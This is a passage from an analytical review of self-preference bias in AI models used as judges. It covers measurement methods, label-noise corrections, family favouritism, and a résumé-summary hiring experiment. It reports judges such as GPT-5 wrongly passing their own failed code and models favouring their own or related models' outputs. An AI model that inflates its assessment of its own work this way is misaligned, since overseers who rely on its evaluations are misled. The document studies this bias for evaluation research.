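| Kimi Linear 48B | 85% | 31.4% | 35.7% | −4.3 |
| Kimi-Dev 72B | 84% | 12.5% | 24.2% | −11.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 11.9% | 27.1% | −15.1 |
| Hunyuan A13B | 83% | 23.6% | 38.8% | −15.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

The difference has a simple interpretation. Let P be the share of pairs in which the judge picks its own answer twice, and C the share in which its verdict survives the swap. Because the designated answer is arbitrary, the baseline should be about C/2. If each contradictory verdict counts as half a win, the self-win rate is w = P + (1 − C)/2, so

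P − C/2 = w − ½.

This assumes that the judge is equally consistent with and without its own text. The measure is then half the selection-rate gap, calculated on pairs of equal quality, where that gap should be a valid test. LongCat's 30.7 points correspond to a self-win rate of about 81%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's −22.9 to about 27%.

Subtracting the baseline can't remove general tastes, such as a liking for long answers, although Yang and colleagues say it does. In pairs written by other models, a taste for long answers helps the designated answer as often as it hurts it, so the baseline stays at C/2. But if the judge tends to write long answers, the same taste helps its own answer in most comparisons. The difference therefore includes any preference for the judge's usual style, regardless of which model uses it.

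For the seven models that failed the competence test, the differences ranged from +18.1 points (Gemma 3 12B) to −10.2 (Kimi K2 Thinking). Llama 3.2 3B had a difference of about zero, but it picked its own answer in both orders only 0.7% of the time, and the designated answer just as rarely. It seems to have chosen almost entirely by position, which would hide any self-preference.

The pass mark is also rather arbitrary. With 100 pairs, the standard error is about four points, so the test barely distinguishes Gemma 3 27B, which passed with 81%, from Gemma 3 12B, which failed with 78%. GLM-4.5-Air was right on only 52% of the clear cases, yet its baseline of 41.5% implies that it gave the same verdict in both orders for about 83% of near-equal pairs. A judge that guessed would do so for half. A fault in the test seems more likely than a judge whose verdicts are consistent but random.

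The paper's results by task type are best ignored because it gives two different figures for Qwen3 235B Thinking's self-preference in text generation, 0.86 and 0.336. Both are far above the model's overall figure of 0.124.

### Is a quarter of a point narrow enough?

When GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the same answer, their scores differed by a median of 0.38 points, and 52% of the differences exceeded the band's width of 0.25. Averaging the two scores helps, but not enough. If the disagreements are random and roughly follow a bell curve, a median of 0.38 implies a standard deviation of 0.56 for the difference between the two scores. The error in their average is then about 0.28, and the error in comparing two such averages is about 0.40. Any errors the two models share would add to this.

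Random errors of this kind bias the comparison. Suppose a judge's answers are one point better than its rivals' on average, and the true differences have a standard deviation of one point. Among pairs with identical scores, the judge's answers will still be better by about 0.14 points on average, because the errors hide some of its lead. Judges that write well will therefore seem to favour themselves a little, and judges that write badly will seem to mark themselves down.

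This effect is too small to explain the largest results. A lead of 0.14 points would hardly give LongCat a self-win rate of 81%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which also writes well, errs against its own outputs. Yang and colleagues found no clear relation between a model's average quality and its self-preference. But for judges whose measured self-preference is within a few points of zero, leftover differences in quality could explain the whole result.

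Changing the band made little difference. LongCat's self-preference was 33.6 points among pairs with identical scores and 26.6 with a band of 0.75, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's was −21.4 and −19.6. This supports the choice of 0.25 but not the accuracy of the scores, because a narrower band doesn't correct the scorers' errors.

In a separate check, three experts grouped 1,000 answers by quality, and their groups agreed with the band on 79.8% of pairs. This figure combines pairs that both methods called equal with pairs that both called unequal, so it doesn't show how many of the band's equal pairs the experts also considered equal, which is what matters here.

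A judge may also have different standards from GPT-5 and Gemini. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 penalizes a habit in its own answers that they overlook, it will reject those answers in pairs they rate as equal. This would look like a bias against its own answers, although Claude might simply be the stricter critic.

### Splitting quality into yes-or-no requirements

A checklist replaces one overall judgment with many small ones, such as whether a reply avoids commas or tells a patient to see a doctor. For code, where a program can check each requirement, Pombal and colleagues used ratios to compare how often judges marked unmet requirements as met in their own outputs and in unrelated models' outputs.

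| Judge | Own failed tests marked as passed | Unrelated models' failed tests marked as passed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52.3% | 50.9% | 1.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.8 |

GPT-5's ratio of 20 therefore comes from a substantial error rate on its own code, with 128 undeserved passes among 337 failed tests. Llama 4 Maverick's ratio is much smaller, but its gap of 20 percentage points is more than half of GPT-5's 36.

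GPT-5's failures may just be harder to spot. About 65% of its failed tests came from outputs that the twelve judges found hard to mark, compared with 19% for Gemma 3 4B. Pombal and colleagues therefore compared GPT-5 with one model at a time, using only tests that both had failed, much as the stand-in control does. GPT-5 was still 5.5 times as likely to pass its own code as Claude Sonnet 4.5's, and 12.3 times as likely as Qwen3 235B's. Each comparison uses fewer than 250 tests, and the interval for Claude runs from 3.1 to 12.8, though even 3.1 is a large effect.

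Repeated mistakes remain a possible explanation. GPT-5 may misread a problem the same way when writing and when marking, and so miss its own error. Another model can fail the same test because of a different mistake, which GPT-5 would detect.

No program exists to check medical advice, so Pombal and colleagues treated the majority vote of five models from different families as the truth for HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with 48,562 criteria written by people. GPT-5 wrongly passed 8.3% of its own failures and 5.4% of those by unrelated models, a ratio of 1.54. Compared with how it scored models in general, GPT-5 raised its own overall score by 4.6 points out of 100, and Gemma 3 4B raised its own by 10.9. Both Llama 4 models scored their own outputs more harshly than those of other models.

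A reference set by majority vote can itself be biased towards the judge's own outputs. GPT-oss-120B was one of the five voters, and its ratio rose from 1.00 to 1.26 when Pombal and colleagues removed it from the vote. Removing the judge may not remove all the bias, because other voters may make the same errors. On the code tests, a similar panel of five, including GPT-5, passed GPT-5's failures 4.2 times as often as failures by unrelated models.

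Ratios near 1 also depend on the choice of comparison models. When Pombal and colleagues compared each judge only with models of similar quality on HealthBench, Claude Haiku 4.5's ratio rose from 0.90 to 1.13, so it went from seeming harsh on itself to seeming lenient. Qwen3 235B went from seeming lenient to seeming harsh, as its ratio fell from 1.12 to 0.95. GPT-5's ratio fell from 1.54 to 1.38, so it still seemed lenient on itself.

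Precise criteria seem to reduce self-preference. On instruction following, Pombal and colleagues found much stronger self-preference when judges chose between two outputs than when they checked requirements, although scoring each output separately did about as well as the checklist. Broad criteria may help less. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, seven of the eight judges still favoured their own medical answers when asked for an overall ranking without the five stated criteria.

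### Favouritism toward related models

A judge may favour its relatives as well as itself. If it does, and they are among the "other" models, its self-preference will look smaller than it is. Spiliopoulou and colleagues give relatives their own term, λ, and Pombal and colleagues exclude them from the comparison. Yang and colleagues keep them, which probably makes little difference when each judge faces up to 19 other models, only one or two of them relatives.

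Family bias varies a good deal between developers. In *Play Favorites*, Claude and GPT judges gave extra points to models from their own family, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of risks to children, used a regression with terms for each judge and each responding model. Judges were somewhat less likely to rate a response unacceptable if it came from a model in their own family, but correcting for this barely affected the comparison between models.

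On the code tests, GPT-5 wrongly passed failed outputs from GPT-oss-120B, its only relative in the study, about 12 times as often as those from unrelated models. GPT-oss-120B was more lenient toward GPT-5's failed outputs than toward its own, with ratios of 9.0 and 6.0. Self-recognition alone can't explain that difference. The two models may share misunderstandings, or GPT-5's mistakes may be harder to find.

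To measure family bias, Awuni and colleagues write a judge's support for a model family as 0.5 + b + g, where b is how well the family writes and g is that judge's extra support for it. With four families, comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others gives 4/3 × (b + g), which mixes quality with bias. Comparing different judges' support for the same family gives 4/3 × g.

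The second comparison found an average family bias of 6.7 percentage points across the four families (95% interval 5.3 to 8.4). Awuni and colleagues then added human verdicts on 248 of the pairs to a regression. Same-family judging raised the odds of support by about 45% without the human verdicts and 47% with them, so differences in quality that people could see don't explain the bias. The two annotators might have missed some differences, since they agreed on only 266 of the 400 pairs they labelled.

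In the medical rankings, judges seem to have favoured a related model's answer almost as much as their own. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* found that judges placed their own answers 1.22 places higher than outside judges did, and their family's two answers 1.27 places higher on average. According to the study, these two effects can't be separated because the family figure includes each judge's own answer. But if half of the judgments behind the 1.27 figure concern the judge's own answer, the other half must show a preference of roughly 1.2 to 1.3 places for the related model's answer.

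### When the methods disagree about the same judge

Yang and colleagues and Pombal and colleagues tested some of the same models, though possibly not the same release of Qwen3 235B.

| Judge | Near-equal chat answers, in points | Failed code tests, ratio | Failed medical criteria, ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −22.9 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +15.2 | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| Qwen3 235B | +9.0 | 0.83 | 1.12 |

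Claude Sonnet 4.5 is strongly biased against itself by one method and clearly biased in its own favour by another. Both results can be correct, because the methods test different decisions. Near-equal pairs show how a judge chooses between answers of similar quality, but they miss a judge that is fair in close cases and fails to mark its own bad answers as bad. The checklist comparison detects that failure, but it counts only undeserved passes, so it misses a judge that favours itself by wrongly failing its rivals. It also misses any preference for tone or style that affects none of the listed requirements.

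Regression estimates one average bias for each judge from all the answers, good and bad, so a judge that overrates its own worst answers and underrates its best could appear to have no bias. Using human ratings to measure quality also hides any favouritism that the raters share with the judge. If raters and GPT-4o both overvalue confident prose, and GPT-4o writes confidently, the regression will count that confidence as quality.

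Like the stand-in control, these experiments cannot detect a general preference for machine-written text, because models wrote all the outputs. In the regression, such a preference would look like leniency. In near-equal pairs, it would help both answers, and in the checklist ratio, it would raise both error rates.

The method should therefore match the judge's intended use. Anyone who wants Claude Sonnet 4.5 to review code should test it on failed code, since its verdicts on chat answers would make it seem too hard on itself.

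## How errors in the quality labels change the conclusion

Any set of quality labels contains mistakes, and they don't have to favour anyone to make a fair judge look biased.

### Labels with random errors

Suppose the judge's own output is better in 800 of 1,000 pairs, so π = 0.8. The judge picks the better output 90% of the time, whoever wrote it, so its quality-conditioned gap is zero. Suppose also that each label has a probability η = 0.1 of being wrong, regardless of which output is better and which one the judge chose.

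| Label | Own output really better | Other output really better | Total | Judge picks its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Own is better" | 720 | 20 | 740 | 650 (88%) |
| "Other is better" | 80 | 180 | 260 | 90 (35%) |

The judge now seems to be right in 88% of the pairs that its own output won and 65% of those that it lost, a gap of 0.22. Most of the judge's apparent errors in its own favour are errors in the labels. Because its output usually wins, even a few mislabelled wins make up a large share of its recorded losses (80 of 260), while mislabelled losses make up only a small share of its recorded wins (20 of 740).

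For the general formula, let c₁ be the share of "own is better" labels that are correct (here 97%) and c₀ the share of "other is better" labels that are correct (69%). The observed legitimate self-preference rate is then c₁L + (1 − c₁)U, and the observed illegitimate rate is (1 − c₀)L + c₀U. Adding them and subtracting 1 gives

observed gap = (L + U − 1) + (c₁ − c₀)(L − U).

The first term is the true gap and the second is the distortion. If π* = π(1 − η) + (1 − π)η is the share of pairs that the labels award to the judge's output, then

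c₁ − c₀ = η(1 − η)(2π − 1) / (π*(1 − π*)).

If the judge is better than chance and η is between 0 and ½, the distortion has the same sign as 2π − 1, so it is positive for a judge that usually writes the better output, negative for one that usually writes the worse, and zero at π = 0.5. Its size grows with L − U, which measures how well the judge distinguishes good outputs from bad. In this example, a judge that never erred would have a false gap of 0.28, larger than that of the judge that errs 10% of the time.

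The next table shows the same fair judge with different error rates and base rates.

| Label errors (η) | Gap if π = 0.8 | Excess win rate if π = 0.8 | Gap if π = 0.5 | Gap if π = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 | −0.22 |
| 0.2 | 0.35 | +0.06 | 0 | −0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | +0.24 | 0 | −0.48 |

Random errors can therefore hide a real bias if the judge writes badly. The biased judge in the earlier table of invented judges had π = 0.2, L = 0.9 and U = 0.4, a true gap of 0.30. Its observed gap falls to 0.16 with η = 0.1 and to 0.08 with η = 0.2, which someone running a small study could easily mistake for zero.

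At π = 0.5, label errors do not distort the gap, because wins and defeats contain equal shares of wrong labels. They can still distort the separate rates. When η = 0.1, the fair judge's illegitimate self-preference rate rises from 10% to 18%, so a study that reports only that rate will still exaggerate the problem. Even so, a rival of similar ability provides a more trustworthy test than a weak one.

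Label errors have a simpler effect on the excess win rate. The self-win rate w doesn't depend on the labels, and random errors lower the recorded base rate by η(2π − 1), so the excess rises by the same amount. If a fair judge and the labels have equal error rates, the excess is zero at any value of π. If the labels have the higher error rate, a fair judge whose outputs are better more than half the time appears to overrate itself.

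Random label errors can also make an unbiased judge fail two checks that help distinguish bias from ordinary judging error. In the model with unequal margins, an unbiased judge's gap and excess win rate had opposite signs, but here the fair judge's are both positive at η = 0.2. An unbiased judge should also pick its own output no more than half the time when that output is worse. The fair judge's observed rate is exactly 50% at η = 0.2 and higher with noisier labels.

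### Why the selection-rate gap is immune

The selection-rate gap uses only the judge's choices, so wrong labels cannot affect it. For the fair judge, it is 48 points however accurate the labels are. But it counts a judge's choice of its own outputs as bias even when those outputs are better. The correct value for the fair judge is zero, and the selection-rate gap is further from zero than the quality-conditioned gap is, even when a fifth of the labels are wrong.

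In the last row of the table, η = 0.5, so the labels contain no information and the quality-conditioned gap equals the selection-rate gap. As η rises from 0 to 0.5, the quality-conditioned gap moves steadily from its true value toward the selection-rate gap, so it increasingly reflects merit as well as bias, which the labels were meant to prevent.

If the label errors are random, the observed quality-conditioned gap lies between the selection-rate gap and the true gap. For GPT-4's verdicts in Chatbot Arena, the selection-rate gap was 0.80 and the observed quality-conditioned gap was 0.52, so the true gap should be below 0.52.

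How far below depends on η, and the counts that Wataoka and colleagues published make it possible to undo any assumed error rate.

| Assumed share of wrong votes | GPT-4's gap | GPT-4's excess win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 | 0.02 |
| 5% | 0.31 | −0.02 |
| 7.7% | 0.00 | −0.05 |

If 7.7% of the votes were wrong at random, GPT-4 would have been right about 95% of the time whoever wrote the better answer, and label errors would explain the whole gap. The random error rate cannot be above 8%, because people disagreed with GPT-4 in only 160 of the 2,012 pairs where it picked its own answer, and a higher rate would have produced more disagreements. The real errors are probably not uniform, since voters are more likely to err on close pairs. But the gap shrinks by two fifths if one vote in twenty is wrong, so it is much weaker evidence than its standard error of three points suggests.

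### Errors that depend on who wrote the text

Annotators may be biased for or against one source. If they dislike the style of machine-written text, they will sometimes label a human's text as better when a model's is better. If the model then judges those pairs correctly, it will seem to favour its own outputs.

Reference models can cause the opposite problem. If they have preferences similar to the judge's, they will make some of the same mistakes in favour of the judge's own outputs, and those mistakes will then count as correct verdicts.

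In these examples, each judge compares its own output with another in 100 pairs, and its own output is better in 50 of them. The fair judge picks the better output 90% of the time. The biased judge picks its own output in 90% of the pairs where that output is better and 40% of the pairs where it is worse.

| Judge | Error in the labels | True gap | Observed gap | True excess | Observed excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
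| Fair | Deny its output a fifth of its deserved wins | 0 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Fair | Give its output a fifth of the rival's deserved wins | 0 | −0.13 | 0 | −0.10 |
| Biased | Repeat half of its errors in its own favour | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Biased | Repeat all of its errors in its own favour | 0.30 | −0.07 | 0.15 | −0.05 |

A base rate of one half does not protect against these errors. The last row is the most worrying, because a judge that strongly favours its own outputs appears to slightly disfavour them.

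Chen and colleagues assume that each of their reference models has only a small bias or that the biases roughly cancel. Choosing reference models from different companies may not ensure this. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers with trusted labels. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and all three erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

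Hossain and colleagues found that frontier models from different companies shared about as many errors as Gemini models did with one another. The errors of frontier models and small open models had a correlation of only 0.07. But the small models were right only 66% of the time, so using them as references for a frontier judge would replace shared errors with many random ones. Hossain and colleagues' results show that an assumption of independent errors needs evidence, though they did not test whether models share a preference for one judge's writing in particular.

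A similar problem arises in fair classification. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (Wang, Liu and Levy, 2020) gives an example with two groups, one with perfect labels and one with a quarter of its labels wrong. A classifier appears to accept 50% of deserving cases in both groups. Measured against the correct labels, it accepts two thirds of them in the group with bad labels and half in the other. *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (2022) shows the reverse case, in which a classifier makes the best possible predictions yet violates equalized odds because label error rates differ between groups.

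Wang and colleagues also prove that errors equally common in both groups do no harm to a classifier that satisfies equalized odds on the recorded labels. This result doesn't carry over to model judges, because the proof assumes that the classifier learned from the noisy labels and has no other information about the truth. A judge reads the outputs and may well be more accurate than the labels, which is why uniform errors produced a false gap of 0.22 in the first example.

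### Errors in a quality score

Regression has the same weakness. Suppose a judge has no self-bias and its score is βQ, where Q is the true quality of an answer. The human reference score R is Q plus random error. Among answers from the same source, the reliability of R is the share of its variance that reflects real differences in quality.

Random error in R flattens the relation between the judge's scores and the reference, so the regression estimates a slope of β × reliability instead of β. If the judge's own answers are better by d on average, it scores them βd higher, but the regression attributes only β × reliability × d of this to quality. The remainder appears as self-bias:

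false self-bias = β × (1 − reliability) × d.

With β = 0.8, a reliability of 0.6 and d = 0.5, the judge scores its own answers 0.40 higher on average, entirely because they are better. Label error lowers the estimated slope to 0.48, which accounts for only 0.24 of that difference, so the remaining 0.16 looks like favouritism. If the judge's answers were worse by 0.5, the false self-bias would be −0.16, which could hide a real self-bias of +0.16.

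The error doesn't average out, so adding more answers only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong figure. When the reliability is known, a researcher can recover β by dividing the estimated slope by the reliability (0.48/0.6 = 0.8), and then subtract the false part.

*Play Favorites* acknowledges that variable human ratings can inflate its estimates of self-bias. Its raters had an average Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement beyond chance, of 0.28. If we treat that as the reliability of one rater, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the average of three raters a reliability of about 0.54 (3 × 0.28/(1 + 2 × 0.28)).

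With that reliability and β = 0.8, noise alone would produce the study's self-bias of around 0.02 only if a model's outputs were about 0.05 better than the other models' outputs. Most average scores were so close together that a lead of 0.05 would be unusually large. Noise probably explains some of the bias, but not all of it. When Spiliopoulou and colleagues removed the weakest models, which narrowed the differences in quality, the size of the estimated self-bias fell slightly for every judge, as it would if noisy ratings caused part of the bias.

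### How noisy real labels are

Few studies measure η directly, but many report how often two labellers agree. When two labellers disagree in a forced choice with a right answer, exactly one of them is wrong, so their average error rate is at least half their rate of disagreement. Chen and colleagues' reference models and human annotators agreed on 74% of pairs, so their average error rate was at least 13%.

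Agreement gives no upper limit, because labellers who make the same mistake still agree. An estimate of η requires the assumption that both err independently at the same rate, in which case

agreement = 1 − 2η(1 − η),

and 74% agreement means that η is about 0.15. If instead the people were always right, the models would be wrong in 26% of pairs.

People also give different answers when they repeat a comparison. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a person, ten participants repeated some of their comparisons after three days. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons, which would correspond to an η of 0.20. When they had originally called one response only slightly better, they repeated the preference in 17 of 29 cases (58.6%). Some of the changes may reflect indifference more than mistakes.

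Labels for subjective qualities can be noisier still. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), two annotators agreed on which of two arguments was more persuasive only 56.0% of the time. That implies an η of about a third, if persuasiveness has a right answer at all. A language model agreed with the majority of the annotators 72.0% of the time, so a single person's vote would be a poor standard for judging that model.

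The choice of labellers matters too. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared language models and crowd workers with the human coders of 14 papers. The average alpha was 0.329 for the models and 0.199 for the crowd workers.

Raw agreement and chance-corrected agreement can differ widely on the same data. In *Play Favorites*, all three raters agreed on 81% of ratings, but alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.28. Most answers received high ratings, so raters would often have agreed by chance. A separate team of experts judged 91% of a sample of the ratings accurate, but any rating between the experts' own lowest and highest counted as accurate. The correlation between the two teams' average ratings was only 0.33.

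*AlphaDiana* (2026), a study of errors AI agents make when solving problems, reports a similar contrast. Two people agreed on 86.8% of 714 decisions about whether a type of error was present, but Cohen's kappa, another chance-corrected measure, was 0.47. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 75% agreement.

Neither the agreement rate nor kappa reliably indicates how much label errors distort the gap. In the example with π = 0.8 and η = 0.1, two annotators with independent errors would agree on 82% of pairs and have a kappa of 0.53. Many researchers would accept labels like these, but a fair judge evaluated with them would show a gap of 0.22.

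You also can't tell from agreement whether labelling errors depend on who or what wrote the text. Annotators who all dislike machine-written prose will agree with one another, and each will give the same verdict three days later.

### Collecting more labels for each pair

If errors are independent, a majority vote reduces them. When each label has a 20% chance of being wrong, the majority of three is wrong 10.4% of the time and the majority of five 5.8%. The false gap shrinks more slowly. For the fair judge with π = 0.8, it falls from 0.35 with one label to 0.23 with three and 0.15 with five, and it takes eleven labels per pair to bring it below 0.04.

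Models on a panel rarely make independent errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral toward another. The majority verdict of 100 people counted as correct. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. A panel of simulated judges with the same individual error patterns but independent errors was right roughly 94% of the time. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

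Kohli estimates the number of independent votes in a panel of k judges as k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ), where ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With ρ = 0.391, nine judges provide the equivalent of 2.18 independent votes. Methods that weight judges by their estimated accuracy closed at most 11% of the shortfall, even with access to the correct answers. Adding votes also does not correct for a preference that all the judges share.

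### Checking some of the labels

A researcher can instead pay for careful labels on a random sample of the pairs. The simplest option is to compute the gap from this sample alone, which removes the noise but leaves few cases. The researcher can also use the sample to estimate how often the cheap labels are wrong, then correct for those errors in the remaining pairs with a formula that epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies this formula to model judges.

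Let q₁ be the probability that a label is right when the judge's own output is better, and q₀ the probability that it is right when the other output is better. The true base rate is

π = (π* + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1).

In the first example, π* was 0.74 and both probabilities were 0.9, so π = 0.64/0.8 = 0.8. The excess win rate can be corrected with π alone. For the quality-conditioned gap, the researcher applies the formula separately to the pairs in which the judge picked its own output and those in which it picked the other. The judge picked its own in 740 pairs, and 650 of those choices (87.8%) were correct according to the labels. The formula corrects this to 97.3%, or 720 pairs. In the other 260 pairs, the judge's own output was labelled better in 90, which the formula corrects to 80. The judge therefore picked its own output in 720 of the 800 pairs where it was better, or 90%. The same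 steps show that it also picked the rival's output in 90% of the pairs where the rival's was better.

The correction requires labels that are better than chance. Its denominator, Youden's J, is zero when the labels are at chance, and dividing by a small J magnifies any mistake in q₁ or q₀. The label errors must also be unrelated to the judge's choices among comparisons with the same true winner. This condition would fail if the labeller and the judge shared tastes.

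The correction also needs accurate values of q₁ and q₀ for each source, and using the same values for all sources can give a worse result than no correction. Fiedler (2026) tested this in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* by having Mistral Large mark biology answers from two models. Gemma 3 12B's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's.

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
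|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference, separate samples | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Mistral Large was much worse at marking Gemma's answers (J = 0.09) than Qwen's (J = 0.38), so applying the same correction to both gave the wrong winner with high confidence. Using a separate error rate for each model removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to be useful. Prediction-powered inference starts from the checked answers and uses Mistral's marks only to refine the estimate. It found the right winner but overstated the lead.

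Fiedler corrected a judge's marks rather than the labels used to test a judge, but the arithmetic is the same. A test of self-preference compares sources, so it should never assume that error rates are equal across them. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used 164 checked pairs to correct a model's classification of 65,704 pairs, and states that it assumed constant error rates. That may be acceptable for estimating an overall frequency, but it would be a poor assumption when one source may be receiving special treatment.

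Estimating separate error rates takes many checked pairs when the judge writes well. If π = 0.8, a checked sample of 200 pairs contains only about 40 in which the other output is better. If four of those 40 labels are wrong, the estimated error rate is 10%, with a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 24%. *Play Favorites* recommends sampling outputs from the judge's own family separately from the rest. Checking more of the pairs in which the judge's output is recorded as worse would also help.

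### Calculating how much error would overturn the result

Without a checked sample, a researcher can still work out how many wrong labels would change the conclusion. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) does this for tools that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. These tools are tested against arrest records, which miss many offences and may miss more for one racial group than for another.

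COMPAS, which scores defendants' risk of reoffending, had passed a test of whether its scores meant the same thing for black and white defendants. Fogliato and colleagues examined how that result could change if some white defendants had reoffended without being caught, while treating the arrest records of black defendants as accurate. If these undetected reoffenders made up 4% of white defendants, COMPAS could fail the test under some assumptions about who they were. At 7%, it could fail regardless of who they were.

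The same method works for GPT-4's 2,238 pairs in Chatbot Arena. Suppose 5% of the votes (112) were wrong, but nobody knows which. If GPT-4 picked its own answer in all 112 cases and voters wrongly rejected it, the true gap would be 0.24. If GPT-4 and the voters both wrongly preferred the rival's answer in all 112, the true gap would be 0.86. The gap would be zero only if at least 154 votes (6.9%) were wrong and nearly all of GPT-4's apparent errors in its own favour were voters' mistakes.

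Fogliato and colleagues note that such bounds are wide because they allow for extreme patterns of error, which are unlikely in practice. Stronger assumptions narrow the bounds. For example, assuming that the 5% of wrong votes are random reduces the range from 0.24–0.86 to the single value 0.31. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024), which reproduces these bounds under different assumptions, warns that unrealistic assumptions give a false sense of security. For judges, the assumption that most needs justifying is that label errors are unrelated to who wrote the text.

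## A hiring experiment measured by both criteria

Xu and colleagues applied both criteria to the same choices between résumé summaries. They accounted for quality both with a regression on measurable features of the text and with human votes. They have revised the paper since August 2025, and the Robert H. Smith School of Business (2026), where Xu is a doctoral student, still called it a working paper in June 2026. The selection rates did not change between versions, but the adjusted figures did. The adjusted figures given here come from the latest version unless stated otherwise.

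### What the judges saw

The experiment began with 2,484 résumés from LiveCareer, a résumé-building website. Job seekers had written them before language models came into wide use. After cleaning, 2,245 had a usable summary, the short paragraph at the top in which applicants describe themselves. The résumés covered 24 occupations, including teacher and chef.

The experiment tested nine models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4-turbo, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2.5-72B, Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama. Each model read every résumé with the summary removed and wrote a new summary of 30 to 80 words. It then judged its own summary against the applicant's. Three of the models also judged their summaries against one another's.

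The judge saw only the two summaries, because the rest of the résumé was the same in both versions. But the prompt presented them as "two candidate resumes for a job position", and the judge had to choose the stronger one based on relevance, skills and experience. The prompt did not specify a job or indicate that both summaries described the same person.

One applicant wrote a summary seeking a customer service position and mentioning a friendly attitude and a talent for resolving network issues. GPT-4o's version lists a degree from Ohio State University, fluency in English and Twi, and work as a teacher, nursing aide, receptionist and cook. A judge looking for skills and experience has good reason to prefer the second, whoever wrote it. If the judge had seen the full résumés, it would have found the degree in both.

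### The two gaps side by side

These are the results against human-written summaries. Gaps are in percentage points.

| Judge | Picked its own summary | Selection-rate gap | Adjusted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.8% | 97.6 | 81.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.1% | 96.3 | 78.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 98.0% | 95.9 | 78.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 97.8% | 95.5 | 71.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 96.8% | 93.6 | 67.9 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 96.5% | 93.0 | 66.9 |
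| Mistral 7B | 78.5% | 57.0 | 28.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 63.0% | 26.1 | 11.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 48.4% | −3.2 | −1.4 |

Xu and colleagues note that the preference grows with model size. The smallest models may simply be choosing almost at random, though.

The design also lacks a control in which a judge compares a human summary with one by another model, so GPT-4o might have picked DeepSeek's summaries over human ones just as often as it picked its own. The comparisons between models suggest this is quite possible.

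| Judge | Rival | Selection-rate gap | Adjusted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.3 70B | 68.5 | 15.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | 27.7 | 12.0 |
| GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | 45.0 | 4.9 |
| GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | −39.1 | −17.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | 1.6 | −3.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-V3 | −6.7 | 1.9 |

GPT-4o almost never preferred a human summary to its own, but it preferred DeepSeek's in about 70% of pairs. DeepSeek also preferred its own summaries to GPT-4o's, but slightly less often, in about 64% of pairs. A crossed comparison of the two judges therefore shows no combined self-preference (−5.7 points), although DeepSeek's gap alone looks substantial.

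The same calculation for DeepSeek and Llama 3.3 70B gives 30.9 points in favour of self-preference. But Llama chose almost at random between machine-written summaries, so this result could occur without any favouritism if DeepSeek's summaries were better.

### How the regression produces the adjusted gap

A conditional logistic regression predicts which member of a pair wins from the differences between the two. Let D stand for the differences in measured features, such as length and tone, and c for the weights the regression gives them. The model is

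log-odds of picking the judge's own summary = β + c·D.

If both summaries have the same measurements, D is zero and the odds are e^β to 1. The judge then picks its own summary with probability e^β/(1 + e^β), and the gap is

(e^β − 1)/(e^β + 1).

For GPT-4o, β is 2.305, so the odds are about 10 to 1 and the gap is 81.9 points. Xu and colleagues present this as a measure of equal opportunity, but the formula doesn't include a quality label. It estimates the selection-rate gap for pairs with matching features. That gap measures bias only if matching features mean equal quality.

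The published coefficients may also understate this gap. The formula assumes that the regression codes the source as 1 for the judge's own summary and 0 for the other. With that coding and 2,245 pairs, the standard error of β should be at least about 2/√2,245, or 0.042, yet some published standard errors are as low as 0.028. The coefficients for the comparisons with human text are also all close to half the log-odds of the raw choices, which for GPT-4o is half of 4.41, or 2.2.

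Both oddities would disappear if the software had coded the source as −1 and +1, which happens when a researcher standardizes an evenly split variable. The two summaries would then be two units apart, so the formula would have to use 2β instead of β.

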